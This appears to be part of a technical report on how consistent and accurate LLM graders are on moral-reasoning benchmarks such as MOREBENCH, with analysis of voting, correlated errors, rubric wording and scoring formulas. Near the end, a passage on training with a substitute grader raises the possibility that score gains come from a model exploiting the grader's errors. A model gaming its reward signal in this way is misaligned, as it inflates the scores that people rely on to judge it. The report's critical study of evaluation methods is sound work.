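Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps least when a grader's verdicts are most evenly split. If a grader gives one verdict in 60% of runs, it takes about 65 runs for the majority to match that verdict 95% of the time. More runs don't help when the split is 50/50, because neither verdict is more common.

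Averaging over items can understate how many runs a majority vote needs. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. If that rate held for every pair, three runs would be enough to reach 95% agreement. Yagubyan found that 11 were needed, because stable pairs gain nothing from repetition and nearly even ones gain little. The 15 less stable pairs needed 15 runs to reach even 90%, and 50 runs were too few to reach 95%. The abstract makes this unclear by mentioning the 15 runs straight after the 95% figure.

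Voting can also change the expected score. Suppose the grader returns "met" for the line about Luis in 60% of runs and handles the other lines as before. A single run gives the bakery answer 11/13 or 9/13, which averages 78% over many runs. A majority vote over 11 runs returns "met" about 75% of the time, which raises the expected score to 81%. With more runs per vote, the expected score approaches 85%. Averaging the scores from separate runs would keep the expected score at 78% and reduce only the noise. Scores from single runs and scores from majority votes are therefore not strictly comparable.

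The verdict a grader gives most often may also be wrong. If a grader is right about a rubric line in only 30% of runs, a majority vote of three runs is right 22% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 runs is right only 8% of the time.

### When repeated runs share their errors

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether voting makes graders more accurate. They formed what they call a jury by sampling the same grader several times at a temperature of 0.7 and taking the majority verdict. One test set was LLMBar, 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead graders.

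The smallest grader, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The same mistakes recurred across runs. Yang and colleagues measured this with an error correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if errors on different runs are unrelated and 1 if every run makes the same errors. $\rho$ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 graders on LLMBar and between 0.664 and 0.706 for graders from MiniMax.

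This does not contradict the assumption of independent runs in the formula above. Repeated runs on one pair can be independent draws, but the chance of a correct verdict differs from pair to pair. Yang and colleagues let that chance, $q$, vary according to a beta distribution whose average is the grader's accuracy, $p$:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

When $\rho$ is close to 1, $q$ is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every pair. The grader is then almost always right about some pairs and almost always wrong about others, so there is little noise for a vote to remove. For a grader that is right 70% of the time, the model predicts these accuracies:

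| Error correlation | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.7 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The model predicted the juries' real accuracy with a median error of 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar. Predictions that assumed unrelated errors were off by a median of 7.8 points.

To estimate the error correlation, a team must know which verdicts are wrong. LLMBar includes correct labels, but a moral benchmark would need human verdicts on at least a sample of its answers, because agreement between runs does not establish that a verdict is correct.

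Yang and colleagues tested juries of different models, which could make different mistakes, at a temperature of 0.1. These juries also did worse than they would have if their graders' errors had been unrelated. All the graders on a jury had the same prompt, which may be one source of the errors they shared.

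## Whether contested moral cases are judged less consistently

When Feng and colleagues swapped the order of answers, graders of general answers changed their verdicts more often on close calls. If verdicts on moral cases are also unstable, the cause might be the moral content or a larger share of close calls in moral test sets. A researcher would need moral and non-moral items on which people disagree equally often to distinguish these explanations. None of the studies below allows that comparison, but several allow a weaker one between clear and contested moral cases.

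### Everyday disputes, retold in eleven ways

The largest of these studies is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). It uses 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Four models read each post and chose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information. The results apply to moral grading only by analogy, because the models judged the conduct in the post rather than another model's answer.

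Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote every post in 11 ways, which led to 129,156 further judgments at a temperature of 0.4. Three were surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view, one to a first-person account without the forum's jargon and the other to a third-person account about "the main person". The other six inserted a persuasive sentence, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found that all preserved the core conflict.

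A flip here means that the verdict on a rewrite differs from the most common of three verdicts on the original post. The table gives percentages:

| Model | Three runs on the original not unanimous | Flips: surface edits | Flips: point of view | Flips: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 |
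| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the first column of figures as a noise floor and conclude that surface edits do little beyond ordinary noise. That column overstates the noise in the other three, because three runs give a model three chances to depart from its usual verdict. If a single new verdict has a small probability ε of being unusual, three runs will fail to be unanimous about 3ε of the time. On a post where a model is evenly split between two verdicts, the two figures are 50% and 75%. Noise alone should therefore produce flips at one third to two thirds of the rate in the first column, or 2.8% to 5.5% overall. Surface edits probably have a small effect of their own, which is clearest for GPT-4.1. It flipped on 7.3% of them, when noise would explain 1.3% to 2.6%.

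Noise cannot explain the verdicts that flipped when the point of view changed, but the retelling may not be the only cause. The prompts in the paper's appendix use the forum's labels, such as "You're the Asshole", for the original posts and labels such as "Main_At_Fault" for the third-person versions. Some of the 24.3% may therefore be due to the new instructions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can also change how deliberate an act seems.

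The persuasive sentences differ from the other prompt changes because some of them contain evidence. For example, if a narrator admits to having reacted this way before, that is a reason for a harsher verdict.

### Which cases flip

To find out whether close calls flip more often, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge 200 of the original posts 15 times. They measured how undecided it was by normalised entropy:

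$$\text{NE} = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave verdict $k$. The measure is 0 if all the runs agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. If twelve runs give one verdict and three give another, the measure is 0.31.

Verdicts flipped about twice as often on posts where a model's answers varied more across repeated runs (higher entropy). The fitted curves predict a flip rate of 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4, depending on the model. The paper gives two sets of correlations between entropy and flips, 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract and 0.23 to 0.49 in the results. The lower set is safer to use because it takes the entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counts flips against run 1, so one odd run cannot inflate both. Correlations of that size mean that entropy is only a rough guide to which verdicts are likely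 to flip.

The flip rate also depended on the original verdict. It was 8.9% when the model had blamed the other party, 29.8% when it had blamed the narrator, 50.6% when it had blamed everyone and 54.0% when it had blamed no one. The order is plausible, but the rates are inconsistent with the paper's reported overall flip rate of 12.4%. Blaming the other party accounted for 55.6% of the original verdicts, so these rates imply that at least 18% of all verdicts flipped.

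In one of the fragile posts, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one when the post ended with a question, but three blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead. His conduct was the same in both versions, and a reasonable person could defend either verdict.

### Changing the prompt and sorting free-text replies

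Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the prompt instead of the story on a smaller sample of 1,200 posts and rewrites. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. Reversing that order changed 22.8% of verdicts on the unedited posts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the task, changed 22.5%. Sending only the post, without instructions, changed 55.0%.

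The abstract reports that the structured prompts agreed 67.6% of the time (kappa 0.55), but the appendix lists average agreement of 71% to 78%, depending on the model. The 67.6% probably compares only the explanation-first and system-prompt versions, which differed from each other more than either did from the standard prompt.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the prompt matters more than anything else they varied. Their sample favours that conclusion because its 1,200 items are divided equally among four verdicts. Half are cases in which GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one, the verdicts that flip most. Only a quarter are cases in which it had blamed the other party, although that verdict makes up more than half of the full set.

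Reasoning at length before answering made little difference to consistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts on 69.2% of items with extended thinking and 67.8% without it.

The replies to the bare posts were free text, so GPT-4.1-mini sorted them into the five verdicts. This is the part of the study closest to automated grading, since one model classifies another's answers. The main text reports that two people agreed on 66.1% of a sample of 100 replies (kappa 0.57), while the appendix reports 67.8% agreement on 59 replies (kappa 0.588). Both figures most likely come from the 59 replies that remained after duplicates were removed, because 39 of 59 is 66.1% and 40 of 59 is 67.8%, whereas 66.1% of 100 is not a whole number.

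A comparison reported only in the appendix shows that the sorting model agreed with one person on 47.5% of the replies (kappa 0.356) and with the other on 55.9% (kappa 0.465), less than the two people agreed with each other. The model classified 40% of the replies as having no verdict, while the people classified 15% to 19% that way. Much of the 55.0% may therefore be due to sorting errors.

The sorting agreed much better with the human labels when the only question was whether a reply blamed the narrator at all (kappa 0.79 to 0.90). Removing the instructions clearly shifted these verdicts toward clearing the narrator. In the full sample, 775 changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 100 changed the other way.

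### Graders with different standards

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, studied grading against set criteria, though for safety rather than moral reasoning. Six LLM graders read GPT-4o-mini's answers to two groups of requests and answered yes or no on six criteria. One group of requests asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as a predicted credit score. The other concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

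The table shows how much the six graders agreed on the English answers. The first number is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters, and the number in brackets is the raw percentage agreement.

| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse? | 0.40 (99.8) | 0.90 (95.5) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77.1) | 0.52 (77.2) |
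| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2) | 0.52 (80.6) |
| Is the response helpful? | 0.19 (90.1) | 0.78 (90.2) |
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 (73.8) | 0.60 (92.0) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4) | 0.03 (53.8) |

Some of the low alphas beside high raw agreement arise because nearly every answer received the same label.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that graders agree less on interpretive criteria, such as safety and cultural sensitivity, than on criteria with visible signs in the text, such as refusal. The table supports this only in part. Warnings are visible in the text, yet on advice the graders agreed less about them than about cultural sensitivity. The subject of the request mattered at least as much as the criterion. Alpha for the safety question fell from 0.60 to −0.04 between the two groups. The graders mostly agreed about whether answers on violence were safe,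 even though violence is a grave moral subject, which counts against the idea that moral content alone makes verdicts unstable.

Much of the disagreement about advice was between graders with different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these answers unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice, while the other graders were more lenient. Haiku applied its standard fairly consistently. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues rewrote each answer in ten ways, Haiku's safety verdicts agreed with one another 84.8% of the time (alpha 0.65). These figures may understate its consistency, because some rewrites also made the answer more or less assertive, which could justify a different verdict. Running any one of these graders repeatedly would have given little sign that graders disagreed about the standard.

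One grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, seemed better at detecting what an answer contains than what it leaves out. It rated one answer safe in English but rated the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, although the English version lacked one too. The bakery rubric's line about Luis could cause the same difficulty, because the answer never mentions his job.

### Steady scores on disputed exam answers

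A grader can score an item consistently even when experts disagree about it. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 models score the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar examination. All of them worked from the question, a model answer and the official grading regulation. The essays are about law rather than ethics, but they resemble moral answers in that the examiners had to judge the quality of the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

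The examiners agreed well on 12 of the essays. The other three essays reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decides the matter. The regulation gives a correct conclusion 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but it has no rule for which applies when the decisive section is missing. One examiner gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2, and the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

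The models did not split in the same way. Of the 26 models, 22 gave these three essays an average score of 5 or more, and 3 gave averages between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came near the strict examiner, and even it gave one of the essays 5.5.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe this as convergence on the majority reading, which gets the direction right but slightly overstates the agreement. Sixteen of the 22 had averages within the majority's range of 6 to 8, two were above it and four were below. On the essay that divided the examiners most, the three models studied in detail gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Under the regulation, those scores are for "acceptable" reasoning, a category that none of the examiners had chosen.

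Those three models also agreed closely with themselves, with alphas between 0.877 and 0.998 over three runs at temperature zero. Agreement among the three was 0.77 on all 15 essays, compared with 0.36 among the examiners. Without the three disputed essays, agreement was 0.79 among the models and 0.73 among the examiners, so nearly all of the models' apparent advantage came from not sharing the examiners' dispute over those essays.

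All three mentioned the missing section in their explanations of all three scores, so they had not overlooked it. They and the examiners disagreed about how much the omission mattered. The criterion "Considers what Luis stands to lose" allows the same kind of disagreement, because it does not specify how much consideration is enough. A grader could return "met" in 20 runs out of 20 while two ethicists who had read the same answer disagreed about whether it met the criterion.

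The evidence for a real dispute comes from only three essays and one strict examiner, who may just be unusually severe. The examiners did not compare standards beforehand, and they might have agreed more if they had. Still, experts also disagree on other subjects where quality is a matter of judgment. In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues recount.

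### How models fare where people disagree

Three examiners are too few to show how people's opinions divide. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from the same Reddit forum, with 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments of whether the narrator was in the right or the wrong. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post to remove signs that it came from the forum. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, at a temperature of 1. These models, too, judged the narrators' conduct rather than grading answers.

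The GPT models came closest to human judgments. The share of their runs that found the conduct acceptable differed from the share of people who did by an average of 0.25. This gap was small where nearly everyone agreed and rose to about 0.34 where people split almost evenly.

If people are split 50–50 on whether an act is acceptable, the average gap of 0.34 means that a model gives the same verdict in 84% of runs on average, so its flip rate would be about 16%. A model's run-to-run variation is therefore a poor guide to how many people would disagree with its usual verdict. Mixing the judgments of all ten models reduced the average gap only to 0.22.

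Russo and colleagues counted which values people mentioned in their reasons, such as care or honesty, and put a different sample of those values in the prompt on each run. This narrowed the average gap much further, to 0.08, and to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas. However, the human shares describe the opinions of people who comment on one English-language forum, not moral truth.

A model can also strongly favor one value over another and still change its answer when a dilemma is reworded. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research overview, describes work by Yuan and colleagues (2024) on 1,730 dilemmas in which both options are defensible. The models favored truth over loyalty 93% of the time, but even the best gave the same answer to reworded versions of a dilemma only 60% to 80% of the time.

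### Error to remove or disagreement to report

Suppose a grader returns "met" for the line about Luis in half of its runs. One view is that the line has a correct verdict, which the grader reaches only some of the time, so the variation is error and the remedy is to average more runs or take a majority vote. With more runs, the bakery answer's average score approaches 77%, midway between its two possible scores.

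On the other view, both a strict and a generous reading of the line are defensible. Akarajaradwong and colleagues place their work in this tradition, citing Plank's (2022) argument that disagreement among qualified annotators can be informative. An average of 77% would then be misleading, because neither reading gives that score. Reporting 69% on the strict reading and 85% on the generous one would be more accurate.

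An average score can be far from every examiner's own score. On the most disputed bar-exam essay, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3. Three models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, all close to the average but at least a point away from every examiner's score. A team that judged its grader by closeness to the average would count these scores as a success.

Choosing a grader by how often it agrees with individual people has a different drawback. If a share $p$ of people say "met" and the grader returns "met" in a share $q$ of runs, its agreement with a randomly chosen person is

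$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If 70% of people say "met", a grader that reproduces the split, with $q = 0.7$, agrees with them 58% of the time. A grader that always returns "met" agrees 70% of the time, even though it never gives the minority answer. If people are evenly split, every value of $q$ gives 50% agreement, so agreement cannot distinguish a balanced grader from a one-sided one.

Repeated runs cannot show whether a given rubric line is contested. A grader may score inconsistently because it keeps misreading a sentence, or score consistently on a question that divides people, as Claude 4.6 Opus did when it scored the bar-exam essays three times. A team can learn more by having several people who know the rubric grade the disputed answers and discuss their verdicts. If the disagreement ends when somebody points to an overlooked sentence, it came from an error. If it persists, the rubric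 leaves the point open, and its designers can either settle it in writing or keep both scores.

Even when both verdicts are defensible, the choice between them should not depend on the order of the options or on a synonym in the instructions, because neither is a reason to read the rubric strictly. The grader should also read the rubric the same way for every model under comparison. If two models both write that Luis should have a chance to own up, and the grader marks one "met" and the other "not met", the comparison is unfair, even though each verdict may be reasonable on its own.

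## How moral benchmarks have checked their graders

Most of the evidence so far concerns graders of general answers or models that judge dilemmas themselves. *MOREBENCH* instead tested graders on moral answers and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. The benchmark appeared in October 2025 and was presented as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote its 23,018 rubric lines, about 23 for each of the 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed every rubric. Each line has a weight from −3 to +3. The grader is prompted to say whether the answer meets the line's criterion, with only "yes" or "no" allowed.

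### Comparing graders with experts

To choose a grader, the developers drew 100 scenarios at random and had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 answer them. Two experts independently judged every answer against every line of its rubric, which gave 7,176 pairs of an answer and a rubric line. The developers chose one of the two experts' verdicts at random as the correct labels, then measured how well 20 grader configurations reproduced them.

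Their measure was macro-F1. It starts with a separate score for each verdict:

$$F1_{\text{met}} = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

Here $a$ is the number of cases that both the grader and the expert pass, $b$ the number that only the grader passes, and $c$ the number that only the expert passes. The score for "not met" uses the number of cases that both of them fail in place of $a$. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, usually multiplied by 100.

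In the earlier kappa example, the grader and the expert both passed 60 bakery answers and both failed 20. The grader alone passed 15 and the expert alone passed 5. F1 is 85.7 for "met" and 66.7 for "not met", so macro-F1, their average, is 76.2. A grader that returned "met" for all 100 answers would still agree with the expert on 65, but its macro-F1 would be only 39.4 because it would never identify a "not met".

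The developers calculated each grader's macro-F1 for each answering model and for two kinds of scenario, those where a person asks for advice and those where an AI system has to act. They ranked the graders by the lowest of these five figures, so that good results on one model's answers could not offset poor results on another's.

| Grader | Lowest of five | Overall | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
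| GPT-5, high reasoning | 77.46 | 77.85 | $156.12 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 76.29 | 77.18 | $1.91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.86 | 77.42 | $20.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 73.98 | 74.42 | $170.03 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 67.87 | 69.54 | $0.58 |
| Human expert | 72.87 | 74.94 | – |

GPT-oss-120b came second at about an eightieth of GPT-5's cost, and the developers chose it to grade the benchmark.

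A macro-F1 of 76 does not mean that 76% of verdicts are correct, because the error rate also depends on the share of lines that pass. If the grader and the expert pass equally many lines, the error rate is 24% when they pass half the lines and about 15% when they pass four fifths. In a 23-line rubric, the grader would then differ from the expert on between three and six verdicts.

Whether that is good depends on how closely two experts agree, and the published figures conflict. The developers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 between the experts. When two raters pass equally many lines,

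$$\text{macro-F1} = 100 \times \frac{1 + \kappa}{2}$$

so a kappa of 0.75 should give a macro-F1 of about 87. The published figure for a human expert is 74.94, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.50. Moderate differences in how many lines the raters pass would not close the gap, so either the two figures describe different comparisons or one is wrong. If 87 is right, GPT-oss-120b falls about ten points short of a second expert. If 74.94 is right, 17 of the 20 configurations reproduced the labels better than a human expert did.

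More reasoning did not reliably improve graders' match with the experts' labels. Raising reasoning from minimal to high increased GPT-5's overall score by 1.8 points and GPT-5-nano's by 5.9. But switching reasoning on lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by 2.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.9. In Huang's study, however, reasoning did reduce the largest yes-or-no biases.

### What the comparison leaves open

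Macro-F1 combines wrongly passed and wrongly failed lines, so it does not show whether a grader is lenient or strict.

The developers ran the GPT-oss models at a temperature of 1.0, but they do not report grading the same answers more than once. Some of the grader's disagreement with the experts may therefore be random noise, but how much is unknown. The developers averaged five trials in one experiment, but those trials repeated the models' choices between two actions, not the grader's verdicts.

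The grader test also used different material from the benchmark. In the test, the answering models were told to write about 500 words in the manner of a trained expert. The benchmark's main results come from scoring thinking traces, the reasoning a model produces before its answer. These are often looser notes, and for some commercial models they are only summaries. Average trace length ranges from 1,272 characters for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-oss-120b to 4,983 for GPT-5-nano. A grader may be less accurate on notes than on polished essays.

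One published example concerns an AI chess tutor that students have come to rely on. One rubric criterion is whether the reasoning considers that stunted thinking would hurt the students' tournament results. The recorded verdict is "not met" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and "met" for GPT-5-mini. The GPT-5-mini trace includes both the coaches' worry about critical thinking and the approaching championship, but it does not clearly connect the two, so a strict reader could have failed both traces.

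GPT-oss-120b also grades its own traces, since it is one of the 14 models the benchmark scores. None of the labelled answers came from it, so the expert comparison cannot show whether it favours its own writing.

It is also unclear whether the grader receives one rubric criterion at a time or all of them together. The published prompt refers to a single criterion, but Scale AI's January 2026 post about *MOREBENCH* describes a grader that receives the full set and evaluates each criterion independently. If one prompt contains all the criteria, their order could affect the verdicts.

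### From verdicts to a scenario score

The printed scoring formula is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j \operatorname{sgn}(p_{ij})\, r_{ij}\, p_{ij}}{\sum_j |p_{ij}|}, \qquad r_{ij} \in \{-1, 1\}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the weight of line $j$ in scenario $i$ and $r_{ij}$ represents its fulfilment. Multiplying a weight by its own sign makes it positive. If $r_{ij} = 1$ meant that the answer meets the line, advising something harmful would therefore raise the score. The developers say the opposite, so $r_{ij} = 1$ has to mean that the answer handles the line correctly, by meeting a positive line or avoiding a negative one.

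The scale is a second problem. With values of −1 and 1, scores would run from −1 to 1, but the developers describe a range from 0 to 100. An appendix explains why they departed from HealthBench's formula but does not settle which scale applies, though the published results do. Averaged over all the lines, GPT-5's traces handled about 59% correctly. Its published score of 61.3 is close to that percentage, whereas the printed coding would give about 19. This report therefore uses the same convention as for the bakery rubric: the weight handled correctly, as a percentage of the total weight.

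The developers print one rubric in full, for a scenario in which a mountaineer must decide whether to continue a research expedition after a teammate shows signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 20 lines with a total weight of 51. Changing the verdict on a line with a weight of 3 moves the scenario score by 5.9 points, and changing it on a line with a weight of 2 moves the score by 3.9.

Some of these lines leave room for such changes. One gives credit for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, but the scenario calls Alex the most reliable climber, so a literal grader could fail an answer that repeats the scenario accurately. Another rewards a clear conclusion, and a third penalises a claim that one option is universally correct. An answer that firmly recommends turning back clearly earns credit for its conclusion, but it is debatable whether it also incurs the penalty.

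The effect of a wrong verdict also depends on the formula. The next table applies three formulas to the bakery answer, with all other verdicts as before. The last column uses the formula from *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study that trained models on the benchmark. This formula subtracts the share of negative weight that the answer meets from the share of positive weight that it meets.

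| Grader's verdicts | *MOREBENCH* | HealthBench | Training study (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luis line "met", lying line "not met" | 85% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Luis line "not met", lying line "not met" | 69% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Luis line "met", lying line wrongly "met" | 62% | 50% | −0.20 |

In the last row, one false verdict lowers the score by half the range of the training study's scale, because the rubric's only negative line accounts for the entire subtracted share. Negative lines make up less than a tenth of the benchmark, so a typical rubric has only about two. Errors on them would have a large effect under this formula.

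*MOREBENCH* also has a length-corrected score, which is the ordinary score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length of a model's output in characters. The correction rescales grader errors too, so a 5.9-point error becomes 4.6 points for a model that averages 1,272 characters and 1.2 points for one that averages 4,983.

### Answers of different quality and with opposite conclusions

The developers also tested the rubric and grader together on answers written by people. Six experts each took some of 30 dilemmas and wrote low-, medium- and high-quality answers of about 500 words each, arguing for a randomly assigned conclusion. Five other experts wrote high-quality answers for the opposite conclusion. GPT-oss-120b graded all the answers.

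Scores differed significantly between the quality levels, which is reassuring, but the task was fairly easy. Writers of low-quality answers were told to ignore important considerations and miss the perspectives of many affected people, the same omissions that the rubrics penalise. Two models' answers to the same dilemma are likely to differ less.

The two sets of high-quality answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.56). The developers conclude that the rubrics do not favour one line of reasoning over another. The test gives little support for this because of how the developers assigned the conclusions.

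If the rubrics gave ten extra points to the more cautious conclusion in every dilemma, random assignment would spread those points about evenly between the two groups, because each group would have the cautious conclusion in about half the dilemmas. The groups' averages would therefore be close despite the large bias. Sorting the answers by conclusion instead of by group would reveal the bias. For the bakery dilemma, that would mean comparing all the answers that favour telling the owner with all those that favour silence.

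The sample was also small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about 9 points in favour of the second group to about 5 in favour of the first.

How the experts compare with the models also depends on the scale. If 0.53 and 0.55 mean 53% and 55% of the available weight, the experts' best answers scored well below the models' final responses, which averaged 72.3. The models wrote longer answers, which gave them more chances to meet a rubric criterion. If the developers used the printed −1 to 1 scale for this experiment, the same figures correspond to about 77%, slightly above the models. Only the first reading would cast doubt on the rubrics as a measure of good moral reasoning.

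### Changing the rubric instead of the grader

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) kept GPT-oss-120b as the grader and questioned the human rubrics. Under the benchmark's instructions, rubrics should contain criteria that most good answers would meet, not ones specific to a single argument. They report that 44% of the human rubrics break this rule and that rewriting them raised model scores by 18.4 points on average.

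In the bakery rubric, "Considers that Luis could be out of work by Friday" would break the rule, because a good answer could discuss his position without mentioning a date. "Considers what Luis stands to lose" would follow the rule but is easier to meet, so a grader that passes more answers under it may still be consistent. The 18.4 points therefore mainly measure how much the standard changed and do not estimate grader noise.

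A closer test of wording used 5,181 pairs of grading criteria, one written by a person and one by a model. GPT-5.4 judged that both criteria in each pair made the same or nearly the same moral point. When GPT-oss-120b graded the same answer against both, it marked the human-written criterion "met" less often. This is some of the most direct evidence that the wording of a criterion affects verdicts on moral answers. However, some pairs were only near matches, so the human-written criterion may have required more detail.

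Zhu and Lazar also had models write their own rubrics for 100 dilemmas. They then asked GPT-oss-120b whether the model's rubric included the underlying point of each line in the human-written one. The table compares the results with the same models' scores for ordinary answers.

| Model | Human rubric covered by the model's rubric | Ordinary answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 | 18.1 |
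| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 | 11.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 | 32.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 | 31.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 | 24.7 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 | 26.8 |

They conclude that even small models can identify most of the relevant considerations, but that open-ended questions don't elicit this knowledge. That may be right, since a rubric calls for a full list of considerations, while a good answer includes only some of them.

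The narrow spread in the coverage column suggests that the grader may have been lenient about what counts as the same underlying point, in which case almost any long list of moral considerations would score well. Two small models scored higher there than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their ordinary answers scored about 18 points lower. The expert comparison in *MOREBENCH* cannot rule out this leniency because it used another question and graded essays. Grading a rubric written for one dilemma as if it were an answer to another would give a baseline. If the bakery rubric covered half of the mountaineering rubric, 85% would be much less impressive.

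A similar caution applies to their finding that models' rubrics contain 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the human ones. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which considerations were unique, and its own rubrics had the highest ratio, at 4.44, followed by Claude Opus 4.6's at 2.88. A consideration counted as unique only if a second method, based on text similarity, agreed, which limits any self-preference but may not remove it.

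### A grader trained to copy another grader

Zhang and colleagues needed a cheap grader for their training study because reinforcement learning requires scoring a very large number of answers. They had GPT-5 grade a varied set of answers with the benchmark's rubrics, then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, to reproduce GPT-5's verdicts. The trained model agreed with GPT-5 on 87.07% of the main public set and 69.21% of *MOREBENCH*-Theory, a separate set of 150 scenarios in which models must reason within a given ethical theory.

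These figures measure agreement with a model, not with people. If they are raw agreement on single verdicts, and both graders return "met" half the time, they correspond to kappas of 0.74 and 0.38. Agreement with experts would probably be lower. Suppose GPT-5 matches an expert on 80% of verdicts, and the substitute is equally likely to disagree with GPT-5 whether or not GPT-5 matches the expert. The substitute would then match the expert on 0.87 × 0.80 + 0.13 × 0.20, or about 72% of verdicts. This estimate can't be made for the Theory set, because *MOREBENCH* reports no expert comparison there.

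In their training study, Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-5 as the benchmark's original grader. The *MOREBENCH* paper and Scale AI's post both name GPT-oss-120b, although GPT-5 scored highest in the grader test. Zhang and colleagues also list care ethics and justice as fairness among the five theories in the Theory set, in place of the benchmark's contractualism and contractarianism. Their study used a different grader and formula, so its scores are not comparable with the published ones.

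A grader's mistakes can do more harm when its verdicts serve as training rewards, because training reinforces whatever leads the grader to return "met", including wording that it wrongly accepts. The best method in the study raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the Theory set from 0.45 to 0.76. The substitute grader appears to have supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so some of that gain could come from exploiting its errors. Having people grade answers from before and after training would show how much of the gain is real.

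### What an epoch repeats

Two other benchmarks of moral reasoning, MORU and ANIMA, average the scores of several graders, and ANIMA's guidance is to run at least five epochs. Averaging reduces the influence of any single grader, but it also hides differences in their standards. If two graders give an answer 85% and a stricter one gives it 69%, the average is about 80%. Replacing the stricter grader with one that also gives 85% would raise the average to 85%, although the answer is the same.

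Both benchmarks have versions for Inspect, an open-source evaluation program. In each Inspect epoch, the answering model gives a new answer to the question, which is then graded. The spread across five epochs therefore combines variation in the answers with noise in the grading.

The training study's average over eight samples per question has the same limitation. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of how well a model usually performs, but measuring the grader's noise separately requires grading the same saved answers more than once.

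The final table sets out which checks the *MOREBENCH* developers report for each of their two sets, alongside the related evidence from elsewhere.

| Check | *MOREBENCH*, main set | *MOREBENCH*-Theory | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 7,176 labelled pairs; lowest macro-F1 76.29 for the chosen grader | not reported | Zhang and colleagues compared their substitute with GPT-5 (87.07% and 69.21%) |
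| Repeated grading of the same answer | not reported | not reported | ANIMA advises five epochs or more, each with a new answer |
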